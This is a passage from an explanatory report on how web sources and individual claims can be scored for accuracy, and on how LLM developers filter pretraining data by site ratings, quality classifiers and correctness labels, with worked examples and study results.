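The researchers therefore used a model with two layers. The first estimates what each page really states, based on which programs extracted a fact and how reliable those programs are. The second estimates which statements are true, based on the accuracy of the pages that make them. After each round, the algorithm updates its estimates of how reliable the pages and programs are.

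In one example, four pages give Obama's nationality as American, two give it as Kenyan and two don't mention it. Five programs of varying quality extract "USA" 12 times and "Kenya" 12 times, so counting extractions gives a tie. The better programs mostly agree about what each page states, so the model can treat many of the "Kenya" extractions as mistakes. It gives "USA" a probability of 0.995 and "Kenya" 0.004.

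More than a billion pages yielded only one fact each, too little to judge them by, so one version of the method combined small pages from the same site. The researchers scored the 119 million pages and 5.6 million websites from which they believed they had correctly extracted at least five facts, about 6% of the pages and 22% of the sites in the data. Just over half of the scored sites had an estimated accuracy above 0.8.

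#### The effect of starting from known facts

To test the results, Dong and colleagues used Freebase, a large public database of facts. They counted an extracted fact as true if it was in Freebase, and as false if Freebase had a different value for the same subject and attribute. They also counted impossible values as false, such as an athlete's weight of more than 1,000 pounds. Only 11.5% of the facts in the test counted as true.

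The researchers ranked the facts by estimated probability and measured the area under the precision-recall curve. This is 1 if every true fact ranks above every false one, and would be about 0.115 for a random ranking. They ran each model twice, once with default starting values for the reliability of sources and programs, and once with starting values based on how often their facts matched Freebase:

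| Model | Default starting values | Starting values from Freebase |
|---|---|---|
| One layer | 0.454 | 0.630 |
| Two layers | 0.439 | 0.693 |
| Two layers, with small sources combined | 0.449 | 0.631 |

Starting from known facts improved every model much more than any change to the model did. With default starting values, the two-layer model ranked facts slightly worse than the simpler one, although its probabilities were closer to the truth on average. It was clearly better only when it started from facts in Freebase. This is what one would expect if agreement between sources needs an outside reference.

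The size of the gain is less certain because the same database provided both the starting values and the test answers, and the paper doesn't describe setting any facts aside for the test. Some of the improvement may therefore come from testing the models on facts already used to set their starting values.

#### Checking the scores by hand

The researchers also checked ten extracted facts from each of 100 random sites with scores above 0.9. They called a site trustworthy if at least nine of the ten facts were correct, correctly extracted and relevant to the site's main topic, and if the facts weren't trivial. Eighty-five sites passed. Of the other 15, twelve had too many trivial facts, such as a Hindi film site's statements that its films were in Hindi, and the rest had off-topic facts or extraction errors. No site failed because its facts were wrong.

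Only 20 of the 85 trustworthy sites scored above 0.5 on PageRank, Google's measure of how many links a page attracts and from where. Across 2,000 random sites, PageRank was almost unrelated to estimated accuracy. Of 15 well-known gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% by PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half for estimated accuracy.

This is good evidence that the method can find accurate sites that few people link to. It's weaker evidence that sites with low scores are inaccurate, because the researchers didn't check a random sample of them. The scores also cover only facts that the programs could extract, so a health site could earn a high score for correct birth dates and addresses while giving dangerous advice about cancer.

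The web-scale system did not detect copying either. Checking 877 bookstores for copying involves comparing about 385,000 pairs, but 5.6 million sites would involve about 16 trillion. Dong and colleagues describe scaling copy detection to billions of web sources as an open problem. Without copy detection, a false claim copied by many sites could raise all their scores.

More recent work has scored even more sites by training models to predict people's credibility ratings. For *CrediBench* (2025), Kondrup, Yang and colleagues assembled monthly maps of 45 to 51 million web domains, with their links and some of their text, and trained models on them. Their best model had an average error of 0.107 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.162 for an earlier method. These models can score a site that states no extractable facts, but they learn which sites resemble the ones people trust and don't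 check their claims.

### Language models as readers

Language models can read many claims that older extraction programs would miss. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that the simplest approach, asking a model which sources it trusts, works only moderately well. Models' ratings of sources had a correlation of 0.41 with ratings based on expert judgements. When models read a claim and its source, how much they changed their beliefs had a correlation of only 0.089 with the expert-based ratings and 0.46 with their own ratings. The models therefore made some use of their own ratings, but those ratings were often wrong.

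*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2024) instead uses a model as the reader in a truth-discovery loop. The system turns claims into questions. For each source, the model answers each question using only that source's documents, or replies that it doesn't know. Software groups answers that mean the same thing, so that "24 hours in a day" and "each day has 24 hours" count as one. The system then takes a weighted vote and sets each source's reliability to the share of its answers that match the result.

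The researchers tried this on two politicians and an account on X that posts breaking news, using the top 20 Google News results to check each claim:

| Source | Claims | Estimated reliability | Actual share of true claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politician A | 388 | 0.175 | 0.165 |
| Politician B | 104 | 0.539 | 0.606 |
| Account on X | 244 | 0.660 | 0.738 |

The estimates are close and put the three sources in the right order. But the politicians' claims came from PolitiFact, which publishes verdicts on them, so the news results probably included some of those verdicts or reports based on them. The system judged individual claims correctly about 94% of the time for the politicians and 80% for the account on X, whose recent posts had less coverage to compare. Hwang and colleagues expect the method to work less well on specialised topics for the same reason.

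A language model can also replace the loop altogether. Kucuk, Paton and colleagues (2026), in *Single and Multi Truth Data Fusion using Large Language Models*, gave a model the conflicting values for one book, film or flight and asked it which were correct. They tested 16 prompts on each of two datasets with several correct values per question, book authors and film directors, and 16 on flight times and gates. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine the share of returned values that are correct with the share of correct values returned:

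| Data | Majority vote | Best older method | GPT-4o-mini, best prompt | GPT-4o, same prompt | Claude Sonnet, same prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book authors | 0.577 | 0.696 | 0.782 | 0.777 | 0.798 |
| Film directors | 0.583 | 0.796 | 0.817 | 0.739 | 0.804 |
| Flights | 0.787 | 0.821 | 0.912 | 0.812 | 0.336 |

GPT-4o-mini beat the older algorithms on all three datasets, but results varied with the prompt and the model. On the books dataset, prompts that used general words such as "entity" and "value" scored between 0.38 and 0.53, worse than a majority vote. GPT-4o scored below the best older method on films and flights. Claude Sonnet did badly on flights, mainly because it returned few of the correct values.

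The model might have remembered airline timetables from its training, so Kucuk and colleagues repeated the flight test with meaningless flight numbers. The best score fell only slightly, from 0.912 to 0.905. The model's main advantage may have been recognising that different formats, such as "J.R.R. Tolkien" and the author's full name, can refer to the same thing. It probably didn't learn which sources to trust, because each prompt covered a single book, film or flight and showed nothing about a source's record on others. The method also doesn't produce a reliability score to apply to the rest of a website.

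### Language models as sources

Truth discovery can fail badly when the sources are language models. Berti-Equille found this with the 13 question-answering systems whose majority vote was right on about 62% of exam questions. The Dawid–Skene method should have done better by giving accurate systems more weight, but it was right on only 50.0%.

The cause was the six systems that shared a weak model. They often agreed, so the loop estimated that they were accurate and gave them more weight, which further raised the estimated probability that their answers were true. In a simple version of the loop, the first round gave the same result as a majority vote, but accuracy had fallen to 51.3% after 18 rounds. The final Dawid–Skene answers matched the six weak systems' most common answer on 98.8% of questions, and the weak systems' most common answer was right only 47% of the time.

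The estimated reliabilities also tended to rank the systems in reverse. Their rank correlation with the systems' true accuracy was −0.62, where 1 is a perfect ranking and −1 a completely reversed one. When Berti-Equille simulated 13 independent systems instead, Dawid–Skene was right 99.2% of the time and a majority vote 97.8%. The method therefore works, but it depends heavily on the assumption that sources make their mistakes independently.

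Berti-Equille's own method, BP-TD, divides each system's influence by the number of systems in its group. The groups can come from a list of which model each system uses, or from how often systems give the same answer. This correction raised accuracy to about 72% and produced a much better ranking, with a correlation of 0.94. Nearly all the improvement in the answers came from the first round, and later rounds were useful mainly for estimating reliability. The gain was smaller on 10,000 exam questions, where the method scored 70.7% and a majority vote scored 67.4%. On TruthfulQA, the method did worse than the vote.

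Identifying the groups by their shared mistakes, as in the bookstore study, did not work when a group was in the majority. Berti-Equille added artificial systems that all gave the same wrong answers to a set of school science questions. The shared-mistakes method was right on about 46% of the questions, because it treated the group's answers as true, which left no mistakes to compare. Grouping systems by how often they agreed, whether right or wrong, was right on about 72%. With information about which systems shared a model, the method reached about 86%.

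Known answers helped less here than in Google's experiment. Supplying the correct answers to between 1% and 20% of the questions changed accuracy on the other exam questions by no more than 0.1 percentage points. Each known answer added only one observation about each system, and there were too few of them to outweigh the misleading agreement on the rest. Google's researchers had used a vast number of known facts to set the starting accuracies. A few known answers were more useful for picking the best single system.

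### Whether developers use these scores in pretraining

No published pretraining pipeline appears to estimate a source's accuracy from its claims and use the result to select text. *Data Strategies for Large Language Models* (Xu, Hao and colleagues, 2026) surveys how developers choose training data. The filters it lists include blocklists of websites, limits on length and repetition, and models that score text for educational value or similarity to a curated collection. None of these compares a site's claims with other sources or a database of facts. Companies keep many details of their data private, so some may use accuracy estimates of this kind without disclosing it.

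Many pipelines remove near-duplicate pages, which prevents some copied mistakes from being counted many times. But a page that repeats a false claim in new words will usually pass this filter. The filter also doesn't determine which of two conflicting pages is right.

Accuracy scores would fit into existing pipelines fairly easily. Some developers already weight each source or group of documents to control how often it appears in training, and they could give more accurate sources higher weights. Coverage would be a bigger problem, at least with Google's 2015 method, which left about 94% of pages without a score of their own. Language models could probably extract claims from many more pages, but a developer would still need enough known facts to start from and a way to recognise copying across millions of sites.

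## Filtering by website ratings and document quality scores

Accuracy scores are hard to compute for the whole web, so developers have looked for simpler ways to choose training text. They can use people's existing ratings of websites or train a quality classifier, a small model that scores every document. The ratings cover only a tiny part of the web, and few classifiers try to measure accuracy.

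### How people rate websites

NewsGuard, a US company, has journalists rate news sites on nine criteria worth a total of 100 points. A site earns 22 points if it doesn't repeatedly publish false or egregiously misleading content, 18 for gathering and presenting information responsibly, and 12.5 for correcting its errors. Other criteria include avoiding deceptive headlines and disclosing ownership. A site gets all the points for a criterion or none, so one that failed only the criterion on false content would score 78, which NewsGuard classes as generally credible. Such a site would probably fail other criteria too, but the total partly measures openness. A developer who wanted a truth label would do better to use only the result for false content.

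Media Bias/Fact Check, an independent organisation, rates political bias and factual reporting separately. Its reviewers look at failed fact checks, sourcing and transparency, and have special categories for conspiracy sites and "questionable" sources.

Wikipedia's volunteer editors keep a list of sources whose reliability they have repeatedly debated. They summarise these debates in verdicts that range from "generally reliable" to "deprecated", and sometimes give one source different verdicts for different subjects. Fox News, for example, has had a worse verdict for politics and science than for other news. Separate verdicts reflect how a source's accuracy varies better than a single score for the whole site does, but each verdict depends on which editors took part in the discussion.

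In *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (2023), Hause Lin and colleagues compared six sets of expert ratings of news sites and found that they generally correlated highly. But raters read many of the same fact checks and can see one another's verdicts, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the same agreement between independent raters would be.

Website ratings also leave most of the web unrated. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) used Media Bias/Fact Check to assemble lists of 3,369 reputable news sites and 710 misinformation sites. By comparison, the web maps behind CrediBench, the dataset for predicting credibility ratings, covered at least 45 million domains. Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings focus on English-language sites, and the two lists omit sites that fall between reputable and misinformation.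 To count as reputable, a site needed a high rating for factual reporting and no more than a mild political leaning, so an accurate but strongly partisan magazine would be on neither list.

Much of the web isn't news, and ratings of news sites don't show whether a clinic's homepage or a hobbyist's blog is accurate. In *Data, Data Everywhere*, Parmar, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2024) used classifiers to sort the pages in more than 90 web crawls and found that homepages of companies, products and people, together with news articles and blogs, made up over 65% of the documents.

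### The charge of political bias

Some advertisers use NewsGuard's ratings to decide where their ads appear, and conservative publishers and politicians accuse the company of marking outlets down for their politics and costing them advertising. NewsGuard replies that it applies the same published criteria to every site, asks sites for comment before criticising them, and gives some conservative outlets higher scores than some liberal ones.

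A lower average score for conservative sites could come from biased raters or from real differences in accuracy. A better test for bias would have people check a random sample of claims from each site without knowing their source, then compare the error rates with the ratings. People could still disagree about other criteria, such as how well a site separates news from opinion.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency for competition and consumer protection, opened an investigation of NewsGuard, and NewsGuard sued the agency. Techdirt's *Newsmax Didn’t Like Its NewsGuard Rating, So The FTC Attacked NewsGuard* (2026) traces the conflict to the conservative broadcaster Newsmax's anger at its rating. Techdirt firmly sides with NewsGuard and regards the ratings as opinions that the US Constitution protects. The case also concerns a settlement that let the advertising groups Omnicom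 and Interpublic merge but restricted their use of lists that exclude publishers.

By October 2026, the case had reached the federal appeals court in Washington. Judges asked NewsGuard's lawyer what harm the investigation and the settlement had caused, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*. The case is about what the government may do to a ratings company, so a ruling for either side would give developers little evidence of whether the ratings are accurate.

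### Unreliable sites in training data

In 2023, *The Washington Post* examined C4, a corpus that Google built from a 2019 web crawl and that Google and Meta used to train models. The newspaper ranked millions of websites by how much text each supplied. The Russian state broadcaster RT was 65th and the far-right site Breitbart was 159th. The newspaper also found white supremacist material and conspiracy theories. Google had filtered C4 partly by searching for offensive words, which would not catch propaganda that didn't use them. The ranking doesn't show how much of the text was false or what effect it had on any model.

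Since then, many reputable publishers have tried to keep AI companies out. A website can publish a file called robots.txt that lists which automated crawlers may visit which pages. Compliance is voluntary, although earlier research suggests that the major AI crawlers generally comply. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues compared the two groups of sites in May 2025. The middle three rows of this table are percentages of the sites that had a robots.txt file:

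| | Reputable news sites | Misinformation sites |
|---|---|---|
| Has a valid robots.txt file | 96.4% | 73.8% |
| File bars at least one AI crawler from the whole site | 60.0% | 9.1% |
| File bars GPTBot, OpenAI's crawler | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| File bars CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler | 48.3% | 3.1% |
| Server refuses requests labelled ClaudeBot, Anthropic's crawler | 24.8% | 25.6% |

The gap had widened quickly since September 2023, when only 23% of the reputable sites and 4.6% of the misinformation sites barred at least one AI crawler. Popularity doesn't fully explain the difference, since 10 of the 14 most popular misinformation sites that the researchers could reach barred no AI crawlers.

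CCBot is the most important crawler for open research because Common Crawl, the nonprofit that runs it, makes the copies of the web that supply most public training corpora. If every site had the same number of pages and CCBot obeyed every robots.txt file, blocking at these rates would nearly double the ratio of misinformation to reputable news in a new crawl. The effect on real corpora is less certain. The researchers did not examine any training data, developers can buy licences from publishers, and old crawls still contain articles from sites that have since blocked CCBot. New crawls are the main source of text about recent events, so any shortage of reliable reporting should be worst for those events.

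The last row of the table is a reason for caution. Some servers refuse a crawler's requests regardless of their robots.txt rules. Misinformation sites refused ClaudeBot in this way about as often as reputable sites did, and fewer of them refused another Anthropic crawler (10.2%, compared with 18.0% of reputable sites).

### One pipeline from crawl to corpus

Most filtering happens after the crawl. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, describe a complete pipeline, which they call DCLM. It starts with 200 billion documents from Common Crawl and goes through these steps:

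1. Extract the main text from each page's code, without menus and other clutter.
2. Apply simple rules that remove pages in other languages, pages from blocked addresses, very short pages and repetitive text. This leaves 19.9% of the original documents.
3. Remove duplicates and near-duplicates, which leaves 13.7%.
4. Score the remaining documents with a quality classifier.
5. Keep the top 10% by score, or about 1.4% of the original documents.

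Each step improves models' scores on standard tests. In a small-scale comparison, replacing Common Crawl's ready-made text with a better extraction raised the average score on 22 tasks from 20.7 to 24.1, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. Parmar and colleagues trained a two-billion-parameter model on data from different stages of a similar pipeline. Average accuracy was 57.2% with raw text, 58.9% after deduplication and 59.5% after quality filtering.

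None of these steps compares a claim with evidence, and some can introduce false claims that no author made. Hugging Face's *FinePDFs* (2025) describes extracting text from more than a billion PDF files. For scanned pages, the best tools were models that transcribe an image of the page, but these sometimes add names, tables or whole pages that were not in the original, and such errors are hard to detect. The tool for ordinary PDFs often misaligned the columns of tables, which could put one country's figure beside another country's name.

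When Parmar and colleagues deduplicated near-identical documents, keeping the one from the older source gave an average accuracy of 60.5%, compared with 58.9% for keeping the newer one. But a corrected news article may be nearly identical to the original, so preferring older text could keep the mistake and delete the correction, and general benchmarks would rarely detect this.

### What quality classifiers recognise

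A quality classifier learns from examples of good and ordinary text. Li and colleagues trained theirs on about 400,000 documents, half of them good examples and half a random sample of web pages. The good examples came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions and answers written largely by language models, and from popular posts on ExplainLikeImFive, a Reddit forum where people explain difficult subjects simply. The classifier therefore learned to recognise text that resembles a helpful explanation.

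It's a very simple program called fastText. It gives each word and each pair of neighbouring words a list of numbers $v_i$, averages these lists over all $F$ items in the document, and turns the average into a score between 0 and 1:

$$\text{score}=\sigma\left(w\cdot\frac{1}{F}\sum_{i=1}^{F}v_i+b\right)$$

Training sets the numbers in $v_i$, $w$ and $b$, and the function $\sigma$ maps the result into that range. A biography of 500 words also has 499 pairs, for a total of 999 items. If someone changes the painter's birthplace from Lyon to Geneva in the middle of a sentence, only one word and two pairs change. The other 99.7% of the items in the average stay the same, so the true and false versions will usually get nearly identical scores.

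Larger classifiers can capture more of a document's meaning, but their scores still depend on the examples or labels they were trained on. For FineWeb-Edu, another Hugging Face dataset, the language model Llama 3 70B rated a sample of pages for educational value from 0 to 5. The researchers trained a smaller classifier to predict those ratings and kept pages that it scored at least 3. They had instructed Llama to consider relevance to school subjects, coherence and clear writing. A clear lesson claiming that people use only 10% of their brains could therefore score higher than a badly spelled forum post correcting the myth.

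Choosing examples from a reliable source does not necessarily help. When Li and colleagues used Wikipedia articles as the good examples, the resulting model scored 35.7 on the 22 tasks, compared with 41.0 when they used the instructions and Reddit posts. Wikipedia is probably more accurate than Reddit, but it contains few questions and answers of the kind that benchmarks use. Keeping the pages with the highest PageRank was worse than using no model-based filter at all. People's judgements of quality were also of limited value for choosing training data.

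In practice, "quality" means whatever raises benchmark scores. Filtering for it can indirectly improve a model's factual knowledge, because text that helps a model pass exams must contain many correct facts. In tests with seven-billion-parameter models, accuracy on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, ranged from 35% to 44% depending on the filter. But most exam questions have settled textbook answers, so they are a poor test of whether a filter has removed popular myths or false news.

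The problem is most serious in subjects where readers most need accuracy. Parmar and colleagues found that explanatory articles and news about science and health were especially likely to be rated high quality. Good medical writing belongs in a corpus, but a skilled seller of false cures would imitate its style.

### Labels for correctness

One large dataset, *Essential-Web v1.0* (Hojel, Pust and colleagues, 2025), does include a label for correctness. It labels 23.6 billion web documents in 12 categories, including subject, type of page and "technical correctness". The correctness label has five levels. The lowest is for documents with significant errors that undermine their content, and the highest is for those with "exceptional technical correctness, formal proofs, flawless technical content" and mastery of the material. An "indeterminate" label is also available for documents that offer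 too little to judge.

This scale measures sophistication as well as truth. A list of a museum's opening hours can be correct but give its writer no chance to show mastery. A long proof with one fatal error may look more impressive than a short, accurate explanation.

Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, labelled 104.6 million documents, and the researchers trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model to imitate it. The smaller model then labelled the whole dataset in about 90,000 hours of processor time. Neither model looked anything up, so a correctness label is a judgement based on the text and what the model had learned in training.

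To validate the labels, Hojel and colleagues compared them with those of two stronger models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They measured agreement with a version of Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa=\frac{P_o-P_e}{1-P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the share of documents on which two labellers agree, and $P_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. On a random sample, the 32-billion-parameter model scored 0.52 for technical correctness, its lowest score across the 12 categories. It scored 0.88 for education level, which suggests that models agree much more readily on a text's intended audience than on its correctness.

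The small model did better than its teacher, with a kappa of 0.72, but this doesn't mean that it had learned to judge facts. On science documents, where it also beat its teacher, the agreement expected by chance was 55% for the teacher and 78% for the small model. This can happen when a model uses the common labels more often or gives more documents two labels. The researchers allowed a second label and counted any overlap as agreement, so "mostly correct or highly correct" would match "highly correct or exceptionally correct".

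People checked even less, with six annotators labelling 1,150 documents only for subject, type of page, depth of reasoning and education level. They agreed more with the language models than with each other, and the researchers took this as support for using models as the reference. That may be reasonable for those categories, but agreement between models is weak evidence of correctness, since language models often share the same mistakes.

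The effect of filtering on the label is also unclear. Hojel and colleagues trained a model with 2.3 billion parameters on general web text, then continued its training on various filtered datasets:

| Test | More general web text | Filter that includes the correctness label | Another filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 4.8% | 21.3% | 22.4%, with a mathematics classifier and no correctness label |
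| MMLU computer science | 32.0% | 29.0% | 47.0%, with the DCLM classifier and no correctness label |
| MMLU medicine | 31.0% | 29.5% | 39.2%, with the correctness label and the DCLM classifier |

Each filter also selected documents by subject and other labels, so none of these comparisons isolates the effect of correctness. In mathematics, nearly all the improvement could have come from training on more mathematics. In medicine, requiring "highly correct" documents did not improve the MMLU score until the researchers added the DCLM classifier, which selects for helpful explanations. To isolate the effect of correctness, researchers could train two models on equal amounts of text about the same subjects, one with the correctness filter and one without, and then count each model's factual errors.

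A more recent system takes its document labels from human ratings of websites. Chandra, El Filali and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, trained a small model to give articles a reliability score from 0.1 to 1. They began with a weighted average of three ratings of the article's source:

$$\text{base score}=0.4\,M+0.35\,A+0.25\,N$$

where $M$, $A$ and $N$ are the ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, Ad Fontes Media and NewsGuard. Every article from a site therefore starts with the same score, including the site's worst mistake.

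Most of these scores were high, so the researchers created less reliable examples by generating fake articles and by damaging real ones in eight ways. They multiplied the score of each damaged article by the share of its information that a reader could recover, as estimated by three language models. If an article starts at 0.9, replacing words with their opposites reduces its score to 0.36, and corrupting its numbers reduces it to 0.45. Cutting its words down to their stems leaves most facts intact but reduces the score to 0.56 because the text is harder to read, so the label combines accuracy with readability.

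Chandra and colleagues kept the sources in the training and test sets separate, so the model could not succeed by memorising which sites were good. But the test labels were made the same way as the training labels. A low error shows that the model can predict a site's rating and detect damaged text, but it is much weaker evidence that the model can recognise a well-written falsehood.

### Why weapons are easier to filter than falsehoods

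Filtering can keep specific knowledge out of a model if the unwanted text is recognisable. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, tried this at Anthropic with information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They scored each document for harmfulness, removed those above a threshold and trained models from scratch. They used the same number of documents to train models with and without the filter.

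Accuracy on multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would give 25%, so the filter removed about a third of the model's advantage over chance. It did not significantly reduce performance on general knowledge, ordinary prose, code, or harmless chemistry and biology. Results for mathematics varied more across thresholds.

The researchers had no labelled documents for comparing their classifiers, so they used language models to generate some. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large model following written instructions, did best on these, with an F1 score of 0.96 against 0.94 for a much smaller model trained on labelled examples. Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so they used it to recheck documents that the small model had flagged. This two-step filter worked worse, and the resulting model had slightly more knowledge of weapons than one trained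 without any filter. Chen and colleagues suspect that real web pages differ too much from the synthetic ones. A truth classifier that did well on machine-written falsehoods could fail for the same reason.

Filtering out false documents would also be harder than filtering out dangerous topics. A document about making a nerve agent contains the names of chemicals and procedures, so a classifier can identify its topic from its words. Wording usually doesn't reveal whether a document is false. "The vaccine causes infertility" and "the vaccine does not cause infertility" share nearly all their words, and a filter that removed both would delete the correction along with the myth. A classifier can separate them only if it already has the correct answer or can look for evidence elsewhere. Some kinds of falsehood do have recognizable wording, such as a scam's promise of guaranteed returns, and a topic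 filter could catch many of those.

### What developers disclose

Leading developers have published little about whether they check training text for accuracy. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2026) reviewed 55 technical papers on language models and their datasets for any mention of filters that remove harmful text. The reports for OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude, DeepSeek-V3 and xAI's Grok-2 did not mention any. Google's report on Gemini referred only to filtering "based on our policies". Its report on the smaller Gemma models mentioned rules and classifiers that remove harmful or low-quality content, but gave little detail.

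Stranisci and Hardmeier's survey covers eight kinds of method, including toxicity classifiers, but none checks whether claims are true. The closest are selecting text from authoritative sources, such as Wikipedia, and removing pages that differ too much from them. However, Stranisci and Hardmeier were studying harm to vulnerable groups, and their search terms included "toxic" and "hate" but not "accuracy". They also cover only models from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may have better filters.

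Later reports tended to be vaguer than those from the first wave of documentation. When developers don't disclose how they filtered their data, outsiders can't assess a claim that it is "high-quality", because they can't tell whether the developer excluded unreliable sites, preferred fluent writing or did something else.

### What filtering removes along with the errors

Removing unreliable sites also removes their accurate articles. Suppose a corpus has 100,000 articles from reputable sites, of which 2% are false, and 20,000 from unreliable sites, of which 40% are false. Dropping the unreliable sites reduces the share of false articles from 8.3% to 2%, but it also deletes 12,000 accurate articles, about 11% of all the accurate ones. This may be worthwhile if other sites cover the same events, but not if an unreliable local site is the only source of news about its town.

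Quality filters can remove many more mentions of people than toxicity filters do. Stranisci and Hardmeier applied seven filters to samples from a 2024 web crawl and counted how many mentions of real people each one removed. A filter that favoured text resembling Wikipedia removed 11–17% of mentions, depending on the people's gender and origin. One that favoured pages resembling those that Reddit users had recommended removed 33–45%. The toxicity filters removed at most about 4%, although most of them removed a larger share of mentions of women than of men.

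These losses matter because models learn rare facts poorly. A person with ten mentions in the crawl might have only six after the stricter filter, and the missing pages could include the ones that contradicted a mistake.

A model trained only on reliable text may also be worse at recognising unreliable text. According to research that Stranisci and Hardmeier cite, removing toxic pages from a pretraining corpus makes the model worse at identifying toxicity. Removing misinformation could have a similar effect, since a model needs some exposure to a conspiracy theory to recognise when a user is repeating it. The loss might be smaller, because fact-checkers and historians quote falsehoods while explaining why they are wrong, and a filter based on site ratings would usually keep their pages.

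Developers could instead keep unreliable pages and label them as unreliable. Chen and colleagues point out that when this approach is used for weapons information, the model still learns the dangerous material and a determined user may be able to extract it. The same risk is easier to accept for misinformation, because a model that can accurately describe a false cure is also better able to warn people about it.

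## Checking claims one by one

Software that checks individual claims usually works in five steps. It splits the text into claims, rewrites each one so that it makes sense alone, looks for evidence, gives a verdict and combines the verdicts into a score.

### One paragraph, step by step

Consider an invented paragraph from a travel site:

> The Eiffel Tower opened in 1889. It is 300 metres tall and was the tallest structure in the world until the Empire State Building overtook it in 1930. The first visitor to climb its stairs was a baker from Lyon. Nothing else in Paris is as beautiful.

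| Claim after splitting and rewriting | What the evidence shows | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower opened in 1889 | Histories of the tower agree | Supported |
| The Eiffel Tower is 300 metres tall | About right in 1889, but antennas have since raised it to 330 metres | Refuted |
| The Eiffel Tower was once the world's tallest structure | It held the record for about four decades | Supported |
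| The Empire State Building took the Eiffel Tower's record in 1930 | The Chrysler Building took it | Refuted |
| The first visitor to climb the Eiffel Tower's stairs was a baker from Lyon | No source mentions the baker | Undetermined |
| Nothing else in Paris is as beautiful as the Eiffel Tower | This is an opinion | Not checked |

The claim about the Empire State Building is easy to get wrong because parts of it are true. The Eiffel Tower did lose its record in 1930, and the Empire State Building is taller. A checker that finds sources for those two facts may accept the whole claim. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports that models repeatedly make this error, treating a complex statement as one unit and accepting it on partial evidence. Splitting a statement into claims can produce near-duplicates, such as "The Eiffel Tower opened" and "The Eiffel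 Tower opened in 1889". *MedScore* (2025), which studies medical answers, notes that repeated claims can artificially raise or lower a passage's score.

A claim about the height of the Eiffel Tower can't be checked if it calls the tower only "it", so rewriting has to replace the pronoun with the name. *TriQua* (2026) tests for such gaps by having a model read only the claim and look for pronouns or phrases like "the study". Other gaps become apparent only after a check has gone wrong. In an example from *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025), John Smith comments on government regulations in a podcast about electric vehicles. If the extracted claim leaves out the podcast, a checker may find his views on regulating AI or healthcare and wrongly call the claim false.

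The search for evidence can fail even when the evidence is easy to find. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty that correctly named the director of *The Devil's Advocate*. A checker that used only Flaherty's Wikipedia page rejected the claim, because the director's name was on the film's page. *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants* (Chen, He and Li, 2026) reports that language-model systems give the right verdict on 54.2–72.8% of claims when they find their own evidence, and on more than 81.6% when people supply it.

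The verdict depends on how strict the checker is. Chen, He and Li tested the claim that 52% of Nigeria's population lived in urban areas. One system found estimates of 53–54%, treated them as close enough and answered "supported", which matched the human label. A stricter system required statistics for the exact year, found none and answered that there was not enough evidence. Chen, He and Li call the stricter answer reasonable but perhaps too conservative.

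The last step is usually to calculate the percentage of claims that have support. Two of the five checkable claims about the Eiffel Tower have support, so the paragraph scores 40%. If the checker leaves out the undetermined claim, the score is 50%. Both scores give every claim the same weight, so in a medical article a wrong dose would count no more than a wrong publication date.

### What human fact-checkers provide

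Professional fact-checkers rarely use a plain true-or-false label. PolitiFact, a US organisation, has six ratings, from "True" through "Half True" to "Pants on Fire". AVeriTeC, a test set of real claims from 50 fact-checking organisations, reduces such scales to four labels: supported, refuted, not enough evidence, and conflicting evidence or cherry-picking.

Many organisations publish their verdicts in a shared format called ClaimReview, which search engines and social media platforms can read. Each record contains the claim, a link to where it appeared, the rating, the fact-checker's name and the date. According to *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026), ClaimReview was the main fact-checking layer for Google Search, Bing and Facebook before 2025. That project collected 236,954 records in dozens of languages.

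Fact-checkers generally agree when they check the same claim. *"Fact-checking" fact checkers* (2023), by researchers at Pennsylvania State University, matched 749 claims that both PolitiFact and Snopes had checked. After allowing for small differences between the two sites' rating scales, it found one conflicting verdict. But fact-checkers tend to choose claims they can settle, so this result is weaker evidence of how they would label ordinary web text.

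Paid annotators also agree fairly often on simple facts. In *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), pairs of freelancers checked machine-written biographies against Wikipedia and agreed on 88–96% of claims. Claims from long research reports are harder to check. The experts who labelled 944 of them for *DeepFact* (2026) revised their verdicts over three rounds of audits.

Fact-checkers mostly check claims that someone already suspects are false, because they have little time and a false claim that is spreading can do harm. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025) cites an estimate that more than 400 organisations carry out about 110,000 checks a year. The UK charity Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (2026) reports that AI-generated false content now makes up nearly a quarter of what the charity checks.

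This selection makes checked claims an unrepresentative sample of what people say. *Evaluating open-source Large Language Models for automated fact-checking* (2025) collected 60,000 checked claims in English, and 90% were labelled "false", partly because the researchers counted mixtures of truth and falsehood as false. For the first part of 2024, they found only 30 true claims. A model trained on such data could learn to treat most statements as false.

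Some researchers balance the labels by taking two statements from each fact-check. *BharatGather* (Bramhecha, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) did this with fact-check articles about festivals and protests in India, labelling the circulating claim false and the fact-checker's finding true. A small model classified the statements with 96.1% accuracy. But the false statements come from social media posts and the true ones from journalists' conclusions, so the model may have learned to recognise a journalist's style.

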